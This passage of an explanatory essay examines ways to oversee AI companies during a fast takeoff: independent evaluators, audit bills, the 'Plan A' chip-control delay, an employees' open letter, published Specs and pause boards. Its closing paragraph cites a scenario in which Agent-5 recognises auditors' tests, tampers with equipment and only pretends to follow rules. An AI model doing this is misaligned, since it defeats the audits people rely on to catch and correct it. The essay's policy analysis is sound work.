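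Even if a lab's employees are willing to share what they know, a small team of evaluators may not be able to read it all. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but Krell says banks get whole teams with rotating staff. Bank examiners also have legal authority, while AI companies let evaluators in voluntarily and largely set the terms. Anthropic also pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

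Legislation could deal with some of this. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would make frontier developers hire licensed auditors, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for mandatory independent evaluation. The evaluators would need to be in place before the superhuman coder arrives. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic, so a new team that started when the coder arrived might not report until the third month of the takeoff.

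Even if OpenBrain promised not to censor its evaluators, a government as secretive as the one in AI 2027 could still classify what they found. Congress would have to guarantee the evaluators a way to report to it directly.

### Buying more time

A longer takeoff would give slower institutions time to take part. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China delay superintelligence by ten years under Plan A. Without their action, it would have arrived in 2030.

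Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the delay works. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones and put them in data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep training and selling AI, but both governments limit how capable it can be and raise the limit together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those AIs to work on alignment. Around 2040, if people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make policy.

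The plan limits the delay because the deal might not last. The team estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Arms control treaties also break down. Russia suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty, the last one limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in 2026.

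Ten more years would include the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Voters would also know much more if companies were open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios they should be. But the plan starts with a deal between two leaders, and most other countries join as observers without a real vote. The extra time would make it easier for those countries to demand one.

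The plan's deadline may already be too close. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare, while Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The two governments might have to pause large-scale AI research while they build the monitoring system. According to the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, the scenario includes a ban of about six months on such research in 2029. All this requires unusual political will, which is present in the scenario because it assumes that America makes only good choices.

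Another objection is that controlling chips won't stop ideas from spreading. A commenter on the AI 2040 announcement argues that researchers who can communicate freely will probably find a way to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, so the commenter would restrict what they can publish. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Plan A also tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but the openness that lets outsiders take part also helps anyone who wants to cheat.

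AI company employees made a more modest request in July 2026, when their open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for the ability to control the pace of frontier AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories from the leading companies and says OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed it. The letter doesn't bind the companies or give outsiders any authority, and one company might reasonably refuse to slow down unless its rivals did.

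The letter's main strength is that the companies still need the people who signed it. In AI 2027, protests by OpenBrain's employees stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. Employees will lose much of that leverage when AI can do their jobs, so they would need to use it within four or five months of the superhuman coder's arrival.

### Limiting what the few can do

Even if outsiders get a vote, a small group will still control the AI from day to day. One way to limit that group's power is to make companies publish the Spec, so that outsiders can see whom the AI is supposed to obey. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish theirs. But a company could train its internal models to follow different rules, and the chief executive in the takeover story relies on a private AI with almost no rules. The AI Futures Project suggests that all sufficiently powerful AIs should have to follow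 the Spec, including those used only inside the company.

The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 splits command among its members and lets them read one another's logs. In the takeover story, similar protections come too late, because the chief executive corrupts the AIs in August, before the committee is formed. Before the superhuman coder arrives, a company's board could require several people to approve any change to monitoring. The project also recommends designing the security system so that no one person or AI understands all of it. The military could test whether its AIs would help with a coup, and train them to stay out of constitutional disputes when the law is unclear.

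Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger safeguards for a project run by the US government. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject new training runs and any expansion of what the AIs were allowed to do. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause. A researcher who objected to a decision could stay anonymous while someone else argued the case, and the project would have to resolve the dispute. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, an intelligence network that in its first year cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

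Under these rules, OpenBrain's safety team could have paused Agent-4 in September 2027 without persuading the company's leaders first. But Congress would have to set up the board and find qualified members before the takeoff. The proposal also applies only if the government takes over AI development. Congress could try to stop the President from firing the board's members, but since 2020 the Supreme Court has made it harder to give officials this protection.

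None of these rules would help much against an AI that only pretended to follow them. By the time rival companies audit OpenBrain in the takeover story, Agent-5 can recognise their tests and tamper with the equipment. Evaluators with access to the training records would have had a better chance in August 2027, when Agent-3 was still retraining the other models.
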